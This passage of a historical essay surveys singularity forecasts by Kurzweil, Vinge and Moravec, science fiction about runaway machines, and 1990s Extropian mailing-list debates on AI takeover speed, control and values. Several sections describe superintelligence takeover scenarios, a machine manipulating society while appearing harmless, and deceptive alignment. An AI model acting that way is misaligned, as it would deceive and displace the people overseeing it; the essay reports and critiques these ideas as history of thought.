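So doubling the doubling time cuts the result by a factor of more than sixteen. About half of the 20,460 years falls in the 2090s. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a public talk, Kurzweil (2005) expected the next 90 years to bring as much change as the last 10,000. His figure for the century is therefore largely a claim about its last decade, the one he had least evidence about.

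Kurzweil based his dates on computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century. AI Impacts' summary of the book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, gives the later steps. Kurzweil put the thinking of all living people at 10^26 calculations per second, and predicted that industry would add that much computing power every year in the early 2030s. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he predicted, the yearly addition would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. That increase requires thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months or so. Doubling once a year would take thirty years, so his 2045 date for the singularity needs growth to keep speeding up.

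### Objections to the curve

Progress, unlike computer speed, has no unit of measurement. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post, calculates that the 20,000-year claim implies growth of about 7 per cent a year. That would mean humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. Kurzweil was willing to accept such results, and wrote that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. He measured progress by the time between major shifts, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. But somebody has to choose which events count as major, and recent ones are easier to think of. This objection seriously weakens the 20,000-year claim but affects the chart of computers much less.

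Bess, in *Appendix L*, finds a different absurdity in Kurzweil's claim that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, and the same again in seven. If the times keep halving, they add up to 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on, which never passes 28, so progress would become infinite before 2030. Kurzweil's illustration was careless, because his stated law does not require this. Under that law the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 13, 7, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and those times have no finite total. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, accordingly describes growth that stays finite but looks vertical to people without enhanced minds.

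A more practical objection is that exponential growth always ends. Kurzweil agreed that this was true of any single method, and expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he replied that a new method had replaced the old one each time before. That's a reasonable bet, but four changes of hardware in a century don't guarantee that another will follow.

Faster computers aren't necessarily more intelligent. Kurzweil answered this objection by arguing that software was also improving exponentially, with speech recognition as an example. In 1985 a program cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words. By 2000 one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. However, he rated the newer program's accuracy only as "good", and a larger vocabulary isn't the same as understanding.

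Kurzweil also applied the law to the stock market. In January 2001 he wrote that share prices should triple if investors understood exponential growth, and he expected the idea to lift the market over the next several years. American shares instead fell until late 2002. By 2005 he was arguing that prices during the internet boom had been far higher than even exponential growth could justify.

### Kurzweil's treatment of danger

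Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ends with machines becoming as intelligent as people and does not discuss AI as a danger. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) discusses the danger briefly, in a conversation between Kurzweil and an imagined reader. Kurzweil answers "Yeah, basically" when the reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the chance to expand our minds.

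Kurzweil's 2005 book devotes a chapter to the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (which includes AI). By then the computer scientist Bill Joy had called on researchers to relinquish the most dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil had already drafted his answer to Joy in the 2001 essay, where he defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible.

Kurzweil considered how much technology to give up. He rejected giving up all of it, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski had demanded, or even whole fields. One reason was that people with cancer and other diseases are waiting for treatments. Another, much like Drexler's, was that many industries are making things smaller for their own reasons, so governments have no single project to cancel. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the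 expertise. This argument has the same weakness as Drexler's case against a ban, because work that needs a large factory is hard to hide.

Kurzweil did accept narrow bans. He supported a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, in which a replicator must receive its copying instructions from a secure central server, so copying stops if the server stops. Beyond these, he wanted regulation, police surveillance and defences that work like immune systems.

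Kurzweil's test case for such defences was the computer virus. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defenders had kept the damage small compared with the benefits of the internet. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone by saying that people would take deadly replicators far more seriously. They probably would, but defenders learned to stop viruses by studying thousands of outbreaks, and nobody can learn that way from an accident that ends the world. In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he calls the contest between dangers and defences a race to which "there is no alternative".

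None of this helps much with AI, because a server can control a device by withholding instructions only if the device cannot write its own, and a superintelligence presumably could. In the otherwise friendly *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the book describes the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but does not deal adequately with the threat from AI.

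Kurzweil was calmer about AI because he didn't expect it to be separate from humanity. He thought the new minds would derive from human brains and people would merge with them, so civilisation would "remain human". He therefore wrote that the singularity was "not a grave danger to be avoided", even though he wrote in the same essay that progress would "literally get out of our control". His argument holds only if merging keeps pace with machines that develop on their own. Vinge also hoped that people would become their own successors, but he did not think he could count on it.

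### Three meanings of singularity

By 2005 the word "singularity" covered three different ideas. Kurzweil meant change that accelerates until it seems to break with the past. Vinge meant a point beyond which we cannot predict, where "our models must be discarded". The third idea was Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge thought it would bring about the point he described, and he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Kurzweil included it as the culmination of an acceleration that began with life. Moravec described something close to Good's idea, machines that improve themselves faster and faster, but he wrote mainly about who would inherit the Earth, and his argument did not depend on the future being unpredictable.

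One of these ideas can be true without the others. Technology could speed up for a century without any machine designing its successor, and one laboratory could set off an intelligence explosion in a decade when everything else was stagnating. Two of the ideas also conflict. Kurzweil wrote chapters about life after the singularity because he believed that people can reason about what lies beyond it, but if Vinge was right that they can't, most of those chapters are guesswork.

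Of the three, the intelligence explosion gives the strongest grounds for fear, because it could leave people very little time to correct a mistake. Smooth progress is less alarming because people can see it coming and prepare. According to The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks*, the novelist Charles Stross said in a talk that Vinge's idea "got contaminated" with dubious assumptions from Kurzweil and Moravec about how AI would develop. This criticism is harsh on Moravec, whose book came out five years before Vinge's essay and supplied its hardware estimate.

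### How the forecasts stand in October 2026

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but his range runs to the end of 2030. No one has publicly demonstrated a machine that exceeds the best people in practically every field. But AI systems now do a good deal of skilled programming and mathematics, so the range no longer looks foolish. The levelling-off that would have counted against his prediction has not happened as he described it. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but chip makers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

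Moravec was right about hardware and too hopeful about robots. A graphics card costing about a thousand dollars now exceeds his figure of ten trillion calculations per second, but the card alone can't do what a person does. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) conceded one large failure: there were "still no mobile utility robots to help us around the house". He forecast that thousand-dollar computers would have humanlike competence within another forty years, moving his date from about 2028 to about 2038.

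Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The earlier date seemed wild to many readers in 1999 but is now within the range that serious forecasters discuss. His account of how AI would develop has been less accurate. If computing power per dollar had doubled every year from 2001 to 2026, it would have grown by a factor of about 33 million, and ordinary chips have not come close. Companies made up part of the difference by spending far more on computers. They also reached capable AI by training large neural networks on text and other data, without the detailed copy of the human brain that Kurzweil expected them to need.

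## What did science fiction contribute, including Ben Bova's novels?

Vinge had been writing stories about superhuman machines for more than a decade before his 1993 essay. A novelist has to decide who builds such a machine, what they want it for and how they lose control of it, details that a forecaster can leave out. Some writers of the 1980s and 1990s thought hard about those questions, and people who worried about AI and nanotechnology used their novels as shared examples. Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, later argued against using novels this way.

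### Vinge's three disasters

In *True Names* (1981), hackers meet under false names in a shared virtual world. Government agents catch one of them and force him to hunt the Mailman, a stranger who is taking over computer networks and who answers messages only after long delays. He and another hacker defeat the Mailman by seizing much of the world's computing power. She later works out that it was a copy of a program government researchers had written to guard computer systems. They had dropped the project but left the copy running by mistake, and it kept growing. It answered slowly because it couldn't yet imitate a person at the speed of conversation.

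In Vinge's *True Names*, a program outgrows the job its programmers gave it, though nobody set out to build a dangerous mind. This is closer to what AI safety researchers later feared than a robot revolt is. Vinge made the winners frightening too, since two private citizens briefly hold more power than any government. Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition, two years before his introduction to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

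Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a detective story set fifty million years from now. Its characters have travelled forward inside sealed bubbles where no time passes, and those who came out after the twenty-third century found the Earth empty. About three hundred people are left. Some think humanity turned into something greater, while others suspect a war or an invasion, and Vinge never reveals which is right. The novel illustrates the claim that nobody can see past the singularity by showing that the people left behind might be unable to tell whether humanity had triumphed or gone extinct.

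In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers dig through an ancient archive, follow the instructions they find and start up a hostile superintelligence called the Blight. It takes over people and then whole civilisations. The weapon that stops it does terrible harm to bystanders across the galaxy. Vinge had to invent new physics to tell this story. He divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman thought impossible in the region that contains the Earth. The device is clever and leaves room for human heroes, but it has no basis in forecasting.

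In September 1998, Vinge also debated the singularity with his readers on the Extropians' mailing list, among them Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Yudkowsky and the Australian novelist Damien Broderick. Broderick (2012) observed that for Vinge, Charles Stross and other pioneers of this fiction, the singularity usually begins with artificial intelligence.

### Novels about very small machines

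Greg Bear published *Blood Music* as a short story in 1983 and as a novel in 1985, so he did not get the idea from *Engines of Creation*, which came out later. A biotechnologist makes his own white blood cells intelligent. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects himself to smuggle them out of the building. At first they improve his health. Then they redesign his body, spread, and dissolve most of the life in North America, though they preserve the minds of the people they absorb. Cells already copy themselves, so Bear did not have to explain how to build a self-copying machine, the hardest step in Drexler's plan. The catastrophe starts because a man can't stand to lose his work, which is more believable than the biology.

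Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995) takes place in a society that has lived with assemblers for decades. Household machines build goods from the Feed, a stream of molecules that arrives by pipe. Rebels want to replace it with the Seed, which would let anyone grow anything, including weapons, without a supplier. The dispute shows a political drawback of the broadcast architecture that Kurzweil liked, because whoever can cut off a runaway machine can also cut off a disobedient neighbourhood. In the novel, Drexler's active shields also cause harm. Defensive devices fight invading ones in the air over the city, and the heroine's brother ruins his lungs by breathing the dust they leave.

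In Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny flying cameras. Its programmers had modelled the swarm's behaviour on predators, and outside the building it breeds, learns and hunts. Crichton was a bestselling author, so he brought something close to grey goo to a very large audience. The swarm can chase running people, which is unrealistic because air drags on particles that small much as syrup would drag on a swimmer.

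### Ben Bova

Ben Bova (1932–2020) belonged to the space movement that Drexler came from. He was president of the National Space Society, which formed in 1987 when the L5 Society merged with a larger group. He worked as a technical writer on early satellite efforts and then in marketing for a research company that studied lasers and artificial hearts. According to Virginia Tech's *Dr. Benjamin Bova and “Real Science Fiction”*, his two main editorships were at *Analog*, a leading science fiction magazine, from 1972 to 1978, and at *Omni*, which mixed fiction with popular science, from 1978 to 1982. The reference entry *Bova, Ben 1932-* says he took over *Analog* in 1971 and won six Hugo awards for editing.

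*Moonrise* (1996) and *Moonwar* (1997) are about a company settlement on the Moon that depends on nanomachines to turn lunar soil into things the base needs and, later, to build spacecraft out of diamond. Paul Stavenger, a former astronaut, champions the base until his stepson murders him on the lunar surface with nanomachines sabotaged to take spacesuits apart. Years later, nanomachines save Paul's son Doug from a lethal dose of radiation. They stay in his body, which makes it dangerous for him to return to Earth, where a religious movement is helping to get the technology outlawed. In *Moonwar*, the United Nations tries to enforce its ban on nanotechnology at the base, which declares independence and fights.

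In Bova's novels, inspectors know where the forbidden machines are, but the people they are inspecting would die without them. Drexler mostly leaves this problem out of his chapter on treaties, where he asks whether inspectors could find the machines. A ban that merely inconveniences one country may destroy another, and then it has to be imposed by force. Bova was not neutral, however, since most of his prohibitionists are zealots or men after power, even though the murder in the first book gives them a good argument.

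The war in the second book may owe more to Bova's older plots than to any analysis of nanotechnology. According to Virginia Tech, the American and Russian residents of a Moon base in *Millennium* (1976) declare independence and seize the satellites that control both countries' missile defences. Twenty years later Bova told a similar story with nanomachines. When students at MIT asked him in 2000 how long a space colony would keep sending its wealth to Earth, he told them to read both Moonbase novels. In MIT's *Ben Bova*, an edited version of that discussion, he says settlements will break away as soon as they are "reasonably self-sufficient", as the American colonies did.

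Bova's attitude to danger was close to that of the early transhumanists. In an essay of 2000 he wrote that science fiction writers don't refuse to go somewhere because it may be dangerous, since "with every danger come new opportunities as well", though this holds only for dangers people survive. He had made the case for very long lives in a non-fiction book, *Immortality* (1998), and the same essay described human cells that lived about twenty times longer than normal. "It's not nanotech", he wrote, but an enzyme, telomerase, that lets cells keep dividing. So although he had saved his hero with nanomachines in fiction, he expected the real medicine to come from biology. Going from cells in a dish to whole people was still a big step, partly because many cancers use the same enzyme.

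Bova was a populariser. He said that most of his readers worked in technical fields and that his books sold well at universities and NASA sites, so he may have introduced many engineers to the politics of nanotechnology. But it's unproven that any of them took up AI safety or nanotechnology policy because of him. The dates also limit how far he could have started concern about these dangers. He left *Omni* four years before *Engines of Creation* came out, and *Moonrise* appeared ten years after it, when Foresight and the Extropians had already been discussing them for years.

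### From the mailing list to *Accelerando*

Charles Stross, a British novelist and former programmer, brought transhumanist ideas into fiction. His *Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through a singularity. By the end, according to a reviewer in *Reading List* (2011), machines have turned much of the solar system's mass from "dumb matter" into computronium, material arranged to do as much computing as possible. Stross's superhuman minds grow out of automated businesses and have no special hatred of people. They trade in an economy too complicated for humans to take part in, and the humans have to leave. Moravec had warned that machines as clever as people would be formidable competitors, and Stross imagined what losing to them might involve.

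Twenty years after *Accelerando* came out, Stross told the news agency AFP that the Extropians' list was among his inspirations. He remembered "some interesting and very odd people" who discussed self-improving AI, cryonics and space colonies. Max More went further in a comment at Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, recalling that Stross had said all the ideas came from the list. Stross's own account is safer to rely on, because More was repeating someone else's words about a group he helped to found. In the book's acknowledgements, Stross (2005) thanked Broderick for reading early drafts but did not mention the list.

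The list itself provides better evidence. Stross (2000), in *Re: Singularity in the newspapers*, told other members that he would cite Vinge and Moravec in any article on the singularity, and perhaps Robert Bradbury's "MB's". These were Matrioshka brains, nested shells of computers that would surround a star and use all its energy. Stross called them "truly mind-blowing" and saw them as combining faster chips, nanotechnology and the tendency of living things to fill every available space. In his novel *Accelerando*, which took about five years to write, such computers surround the Sun.

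Readers assumed that Stross believed in the ideas in his fiction. In 2011 he wrote an essay to correct them, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted in *Stross on Singularity*. Stross denied being a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", though he admitted that he couldn't prove there would be no singularity. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), he wrote that he didn't expect superhuman AI to arrive, either suddenly or slowly. He predicted "increasingly solicitous machines" that notice what people need and respond. But this doesn't rule out Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine that is good enough at serving engineers will help them design a better one.

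Stross's later criticism concerned power more than timing. In the Washington talk that The Space Review covered, he worried more that somebody would use AI to take away people's control over their own lives than that AI itself would enslave them. He suggested that corporations already behave somewhat as an AI might, with replaceable humans and obscure motives. In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...* (2023), he complained that rich men had mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. He also warned readers not to expect foresight from novelists, because they are entertainers who mostly recycle earlier novelists' work. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *In defense of science fiction*, agreed that readers can misuse a warning. He recalled that Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading, then heard from fans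 who wanted jobs in it.

### Are stories evidence?

Yudkowsky agreed with Stross that novelists aren't forecasters, and he wanted people to stop reasoning from their books. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the LessWrong page of that name. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that when he raised advanced AI, people immediately brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He said they treated the films as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet, rather than as prophecies.

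He objected that storytellers choose events that are fun to watch. He borrowed Bostrom's example that hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it, even if that is more likely than a heroic war against robots. He added that a forecaster can give a share price a 60 per cent chance of rising, but a storyteller has to decide whether it rises. Each added detail also makes a story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent developments and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent, though a vivid telling makes them feel like a single plausible event.

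His deepest objection concerns which possibilities people consider. Suppose there are 2^100 possible futures. Each bit of evidence halves the number remaining, so it takes 98 bits to narrow them to four candidates and two more to pick the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the candidates. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will really keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is starting from a possibility that a scriptwriter chose without evidence.

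Yudkowsky had himself made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing from a fictional character. Blumenthal's abilities showed only what Vinge had chosen to write, for reasons that might have had nothing to do with his real forecast.

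A story can bring a possibility to mind without showing that it is likely. One commenter on the essay argued that people who read no science fiction tend to picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits, because they have never encountered a hundred alternatives. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that the genre is good for "cultural brainstorming" but rewards drama over sensible problem solving. Yudkowsky's point about the 98 bits still holds, since a hundred stories are a tiny and badly skewed sample of what could happen, but they can still help someone who would otherwise have considered only one future. Even that benefit is uncertain, because another commenter had collected stories about enhanced intelligence and was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained.

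The philosopher Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, goes further and argues that fiction can sometimes show that a thing really happens. *To Kill a Mockingbird* can illustrate how prejudice makes people disbelieve a truthful witness, because the invented trial reflects real race relations that readers can check. By that test, the novels here are better guides to people than to machines. Researchers do hide work from their employers, and governments do abandon projects without cleaning up after them, so Bear and Vinge had real behaviour to copy. But nobody had seen an assembler or a superintelligence, so the novelists had to invent what those would do. Bova's rule for "real science fiction", in the column that Virginia Tech quotes, let a writer invent anything "as long as nobody can prove that it's wrong", which is fair for novels but would allow almost any disaster.

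Citing fiction can also make a serious danger sound silly. One of Yudkowsky's commenters gave a talk on whether self-copying machines might be wiping out civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy, an idea he credited to Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories. He noticed that some listeners didn't take the question very seriously, though they might have worried about more ordinary threats to human survival.

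## Who were the Extropians, and how did they discuss AI and nanotechnology?

The mailing list that gave Charles Stross some of his ideas grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that two graduate students started in Los Angeles. Max O'Connor had moved there from Oxford in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. He and another student, Tom Bell, published the first issue in the late summer of 1988. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and used it for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Bell signed himself T. O. Morrow, and O'Connor became Max More. *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a history of the movement, quotes More telling the journalist Ed Regis that he chose the name to remind himself of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static".

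The magazine's first issue had a print run of 50 copies, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes in his critical essay *The Extropian Creed*. The second issue already covered AI and nanotechnology. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's 17 issues, shows that it included More's review of Moravec's *Mind Children*, a column of nanotechnology news and an article co-written by Keith Henson of the L5 Society. The Extropians started a mailing list in 1991, founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 and held their first conference in 1994. A website replaced the printed magazine in 1997. In a comment at Roots of Progress, More recalled that the founders had no money, and that they started before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement".

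### More's principles

More set out the group's principles in a list that he revised several times. *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (More, 1992) lists five: boundless expansion (including an unlimited lifespan), self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Members remembered them by the phrase "Best do it so!" *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* explains that the phrase is made up of the principles' initials.

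The list allowed members to discuss danger but made the subject awkward, because it treated optimism, like self-improvement, as a commitment to be practised whatever the news. The FAQ lists optimism among the qualities needed to work for a better future. Someone who kept predicting human extinction could seem to be failing in that commitment, however good the argument.

Spontaneous order is the idea that people who choose and trade freely produce a working order that nobody designed, as a market sets prices without a planner. The sociologist James Hughes, a critic from the movement's left, writes in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the Extropians took this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and regarded the state as a force for decay. But markets improve through failure because bad ventures collapse while others carry on, which can't happen after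 a failure that kills everyone. People who think governments make things worse also have a motive to doubt that a machine is dangerous if only a government could stop it. That motive doesn't make them wrong, and some of the Extropians' doubts about a sudden AI takeover were good ones.

According to Hughes, Moravec gave the keynote at the Extropians' first conference, in Sunnyvale, California, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. People who expected to upload themselves could take this as good news.

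More later softened the wording. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* lists a 2003 version in which "practical optimism" replaces dynamic optimism and "open society" replaces spontaneous order. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* also included a question about the dangers of nanotechnology and machine intelligence. But More still distrusted regulation, and he wrote a Proactionary Principle to oppose what he calls "the disastrous precautionary principle", the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers have shown it to be safe.

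### Who joined

Robin Hanson came to the list through Drexler, whom he met in 1984 when he saw a draft of *Engines of Creation*. He joined when the list opened seven years later. By 1998 he was a health policy scholar at Berkeley, and he argued about AI as an economist. His fellow members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, and the programmers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. More says that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Nobody has established who created it, though Finney, Szabo and Dai are common guesses.

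The public archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people. It begins in 1996, five years after the list did, so historians have to rely on the magazine and on people's memories for what members thought about AI before then. Even the messages from 1996 and 1997 may not have been meant for outsiders. Luke Muehlhauser had said that posts from before 1998 were supposed to be private, and a reader who put a copy online asked him why in the comments on his *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

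### AI takeover on the list

An argument about AI began in late August 1996 and ran for more than two weeks. Peter Voss wrote that philosophy, ethics and psychology needed major breakthroughs "before AI outsmarts us totally". He thought people would have a chance of building AI that shared human purposes once they understood how to determine values. Sandberg answered the next day, under the heading *Controlling AI*, that a flexible or evolving AI would probably change whatever goals its makers gave it. Alignment researchers still work on how to choose good goals for an AI and how to make those goals last.

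Sandberg was calmer about competition, because he expected AIs to settle into a niche that only partly overlapped with the human one. More, who wrote the optimistic principles, replied in the thread *Thinking about the future* that humans and AIs might first occupy much the same space for a time. If the AIs had no regard for human interests, that would be "the period in which humans could be at risk". He gave this warning four years before Bill Joy's famous essay.

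On 3 September members discussed how quickly AI could cause disaster. Bostrom, writing from the London School of Economics, thought that a single malicious superhuman AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Dan Clemmensen, who had described several routes to superintelligence that spring in *Paths to the Singularity*, thought weeks would be enough. The machine would add computing power, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to find more computing power. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, answered a member who worried that a machine a million times faster than a brain might shift a whole society's attitudes through reasonable-sounding suggestions, while looking like "a perfectly decent machine". Forste didn't doubt that a superintelligence could do this. AI safety researchers now study a related problem, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves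 well only until it can safely stop.

Forste argued that a superintelligence by itself can only compute, so it would have to build a vast network of sensors and motors before it could do anything else. The objection was reasonable in 1996 but is weaker now, because software on the internet can send messages, spend money and operate other people's machines. Clemmensen hoped the superintelligence would develop a morality that included preserving humanity, and was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help bring that about.

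A week later, in *Darwinian Extropy*, Sandberg complained that everyone seemed to imagine a workstation at MIT that transcends during the night and takes over the world. He expected a succession of minds, first less able than people, then equal, then better, with researchers learning about the risks from each one, unless growth was very fast and uncontrolled. Later disputes about "slow" and "fast" takeoff are largely about how likely such growth is.

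By May 1998 Clemmensen was arguing in *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* that the first superintelligence would probably be one person working with a computer, and that it would take over the world before a second could exist. Bostrom calls a world with one such supreme power a singleton. Clemmensen also wrote that any decision a superintelligence made would be "beyond analysis by humans", which weakens his own forecast that it would decide to take over the world.

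### The 1998 symposium

Hanson thought these conversations wandered too much to test anything. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. His announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, set a limit of 1,500 words. Thirteen people replied. Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, whose work the symposium drew on, were invited but sent nothing. Vinge answered the comments, and an open discussion followed on the list for two weeks in September.

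More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", wrote one of the fullest cases against a sudden break. He was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists haven't managed to raise it. A faster mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. More also doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world in days, because it would need money and cooperation, and so would have to work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show.

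The first half of More's argument is weaker than the second. Cognitive scientists can't edit their own brains or make a thousand copies of their best colleague, but a program might do both. More conceded that millions of fast minds working together would bring swift improvements, so his forecast of slow progress depends on there being few of them, which is doubtful for software. His point about experiments and institutions survives this objection. More still argues with Yudkowsky about where AI is heading, most recently in a debate that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes.

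Yudkowsky's comment was the furthest from More's. He expected a self-improving program to take off in as little as a fraction of a second, and warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He assumed that a superintelligence would work out what was truly good, so he thought people had no rational ground for resisting it. Arguments on the same list later helped change his mind.

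Bostrom argued against the claim that nobody can see past the singularity. If that were true, he wrote, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, since they could not know what their actions would lead to. He thought people could predict a good deal from a superintelligence's values, which its makers could influence. He also denied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rebel and choose a worthier purpose. It could devote itself to turning the universe into the "greatest possible number of park benches". He later made the same point with paper clips. In 1998 he found this hard to worry about, because he couldn't imagine why anyone would build such a machine. He thought it would take a serious mistake to give one unintended values, though much of the later field of AI safety is about how easy that mistake might be to make.

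Sandberg discussed the fear that whoever first had advanced nanotechnology or superintelligence would rule everyone else. He thought this could happen only if nobody could stop the technology, even by hiding or infiltration, and if its owner was far enough ahead to prevent rivals, able to detect them, and willing to act despite the risk of irrational counterattacks. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, because the United States could not keep other countries from developing them. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because advanced AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might help to design a better version of itself.

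### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence looked plausible within years if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Hanson (1998) accepted this milder wording in *Clarifying Timing Claims* but, like More, disagreed with Vinge about the speed of progress. Vinge argued that faster minds would mean faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years without faster brains, and that a century of faster computing had not made it accelerate much.

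Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that their total power could outgrow human brainpower within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That rate is 41 per cent growth a year, so even Hanson's sceptical version is far outside normal experience.

When asked to bet, Vinge said the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small processors. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle", and complained in the messages that Finney and colleagues exchanged that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint was fair, but Vinge had also said openly how unsure he was. *A Critical Discussion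 of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted pieces by eight of the contributors, and Yudkowsky was not among them.

### How fast could machines improve machines?

The most precise exchange came near the end, when Hanson examined a calculation in Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose computers as capable as human engineers take two years to double computer speed. They then run twice as fast, so the same amount of work produces the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, after which speed is infinite.

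Hanson replied that adding researchers had never shortened the doubling time in proportion, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip designers to halve it. In his symposium comment he attributed this to engineers using up the easy improvements first. The same calculation can include this effect. If each doubling needs *d* times as much work as the one before, and the workers double in speed each time, successive doublings take 2, 2(*d*/2), 2(*d*/2)² years and so on.

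| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings take | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1 and 0.5 years | No finite limit on speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years | No finite limit on speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2 and 2 years | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3 and 4.5 years | Growth slows down |

So the disagreement was about the value of *d*, which neither man had measured. Damien Sullivan, another member, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He saw why this loop should give exponential growth, but not why it should explode.

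Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, and that it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. His real reason for confidence was personal: "Because I, personally, think I can do it". He expected to succeed within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. On 18 September 1998, Hanson asked why, if so many experts agreed with Yudkowsky, he could find no coherent analysis of the idea in any publication with editorial review. They argued about the same subject again on a blog ten years later, at much greater length.

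### The forecasts

The seven futurists whose 1995 predictions left Drexler in last place, including Szabo, were Extropians. They also predicted dates for indefinite lifespans and for self-copying machines that consume asteroids, neither of which exists. The table compares Drexler's forecasts with others that members made in the next few years.

| Forecast | Who and when | Date given | Outcome by October 2026 |
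|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers, uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients | Drexler, 1995 | By 2026 | None of the three |
| Computers with the power of a brain | Yudkowsky, 1996 | About 2035 | Reached early, by Moravec's estimate of the brain |
| The singularity | Yudkowsky, 1998 | 2005, as a target | Missed |
| The singularity | Broderick, 1998 | About 2050, perhaps 2020 | Still open |
| A shift to much faster economic growth | Hanson, 1998 | About 2150 | Still open |

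Drexler's failed forecasts all concern matter and bodies, where progress depends on slow laboratory work. The forecast of computer hardware was too cautious. Hanson's date comes from a model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), which gives the economy two modes. In the familiar mode, human impatience limits investment, because people demand a high return to wait for their money. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson estimated the date of the switch to the fast mode from historical trends, so a new technology could bring it sooner.

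Max More preferred not to give dates. He told a reporter in 1998 that a major advance in life extension depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict. Hanson (1998) discussed the published article with More in *The Problem with Futurism*. The article reported that futurists rarely worry about how or when their predictions will come true. It also quoted a gerontologist named Butler, who wanted more money for research on ageing and thought the enthusiasts were damaging the cause with "outrageous statements that have no basis in fact".

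### What outsiders saw

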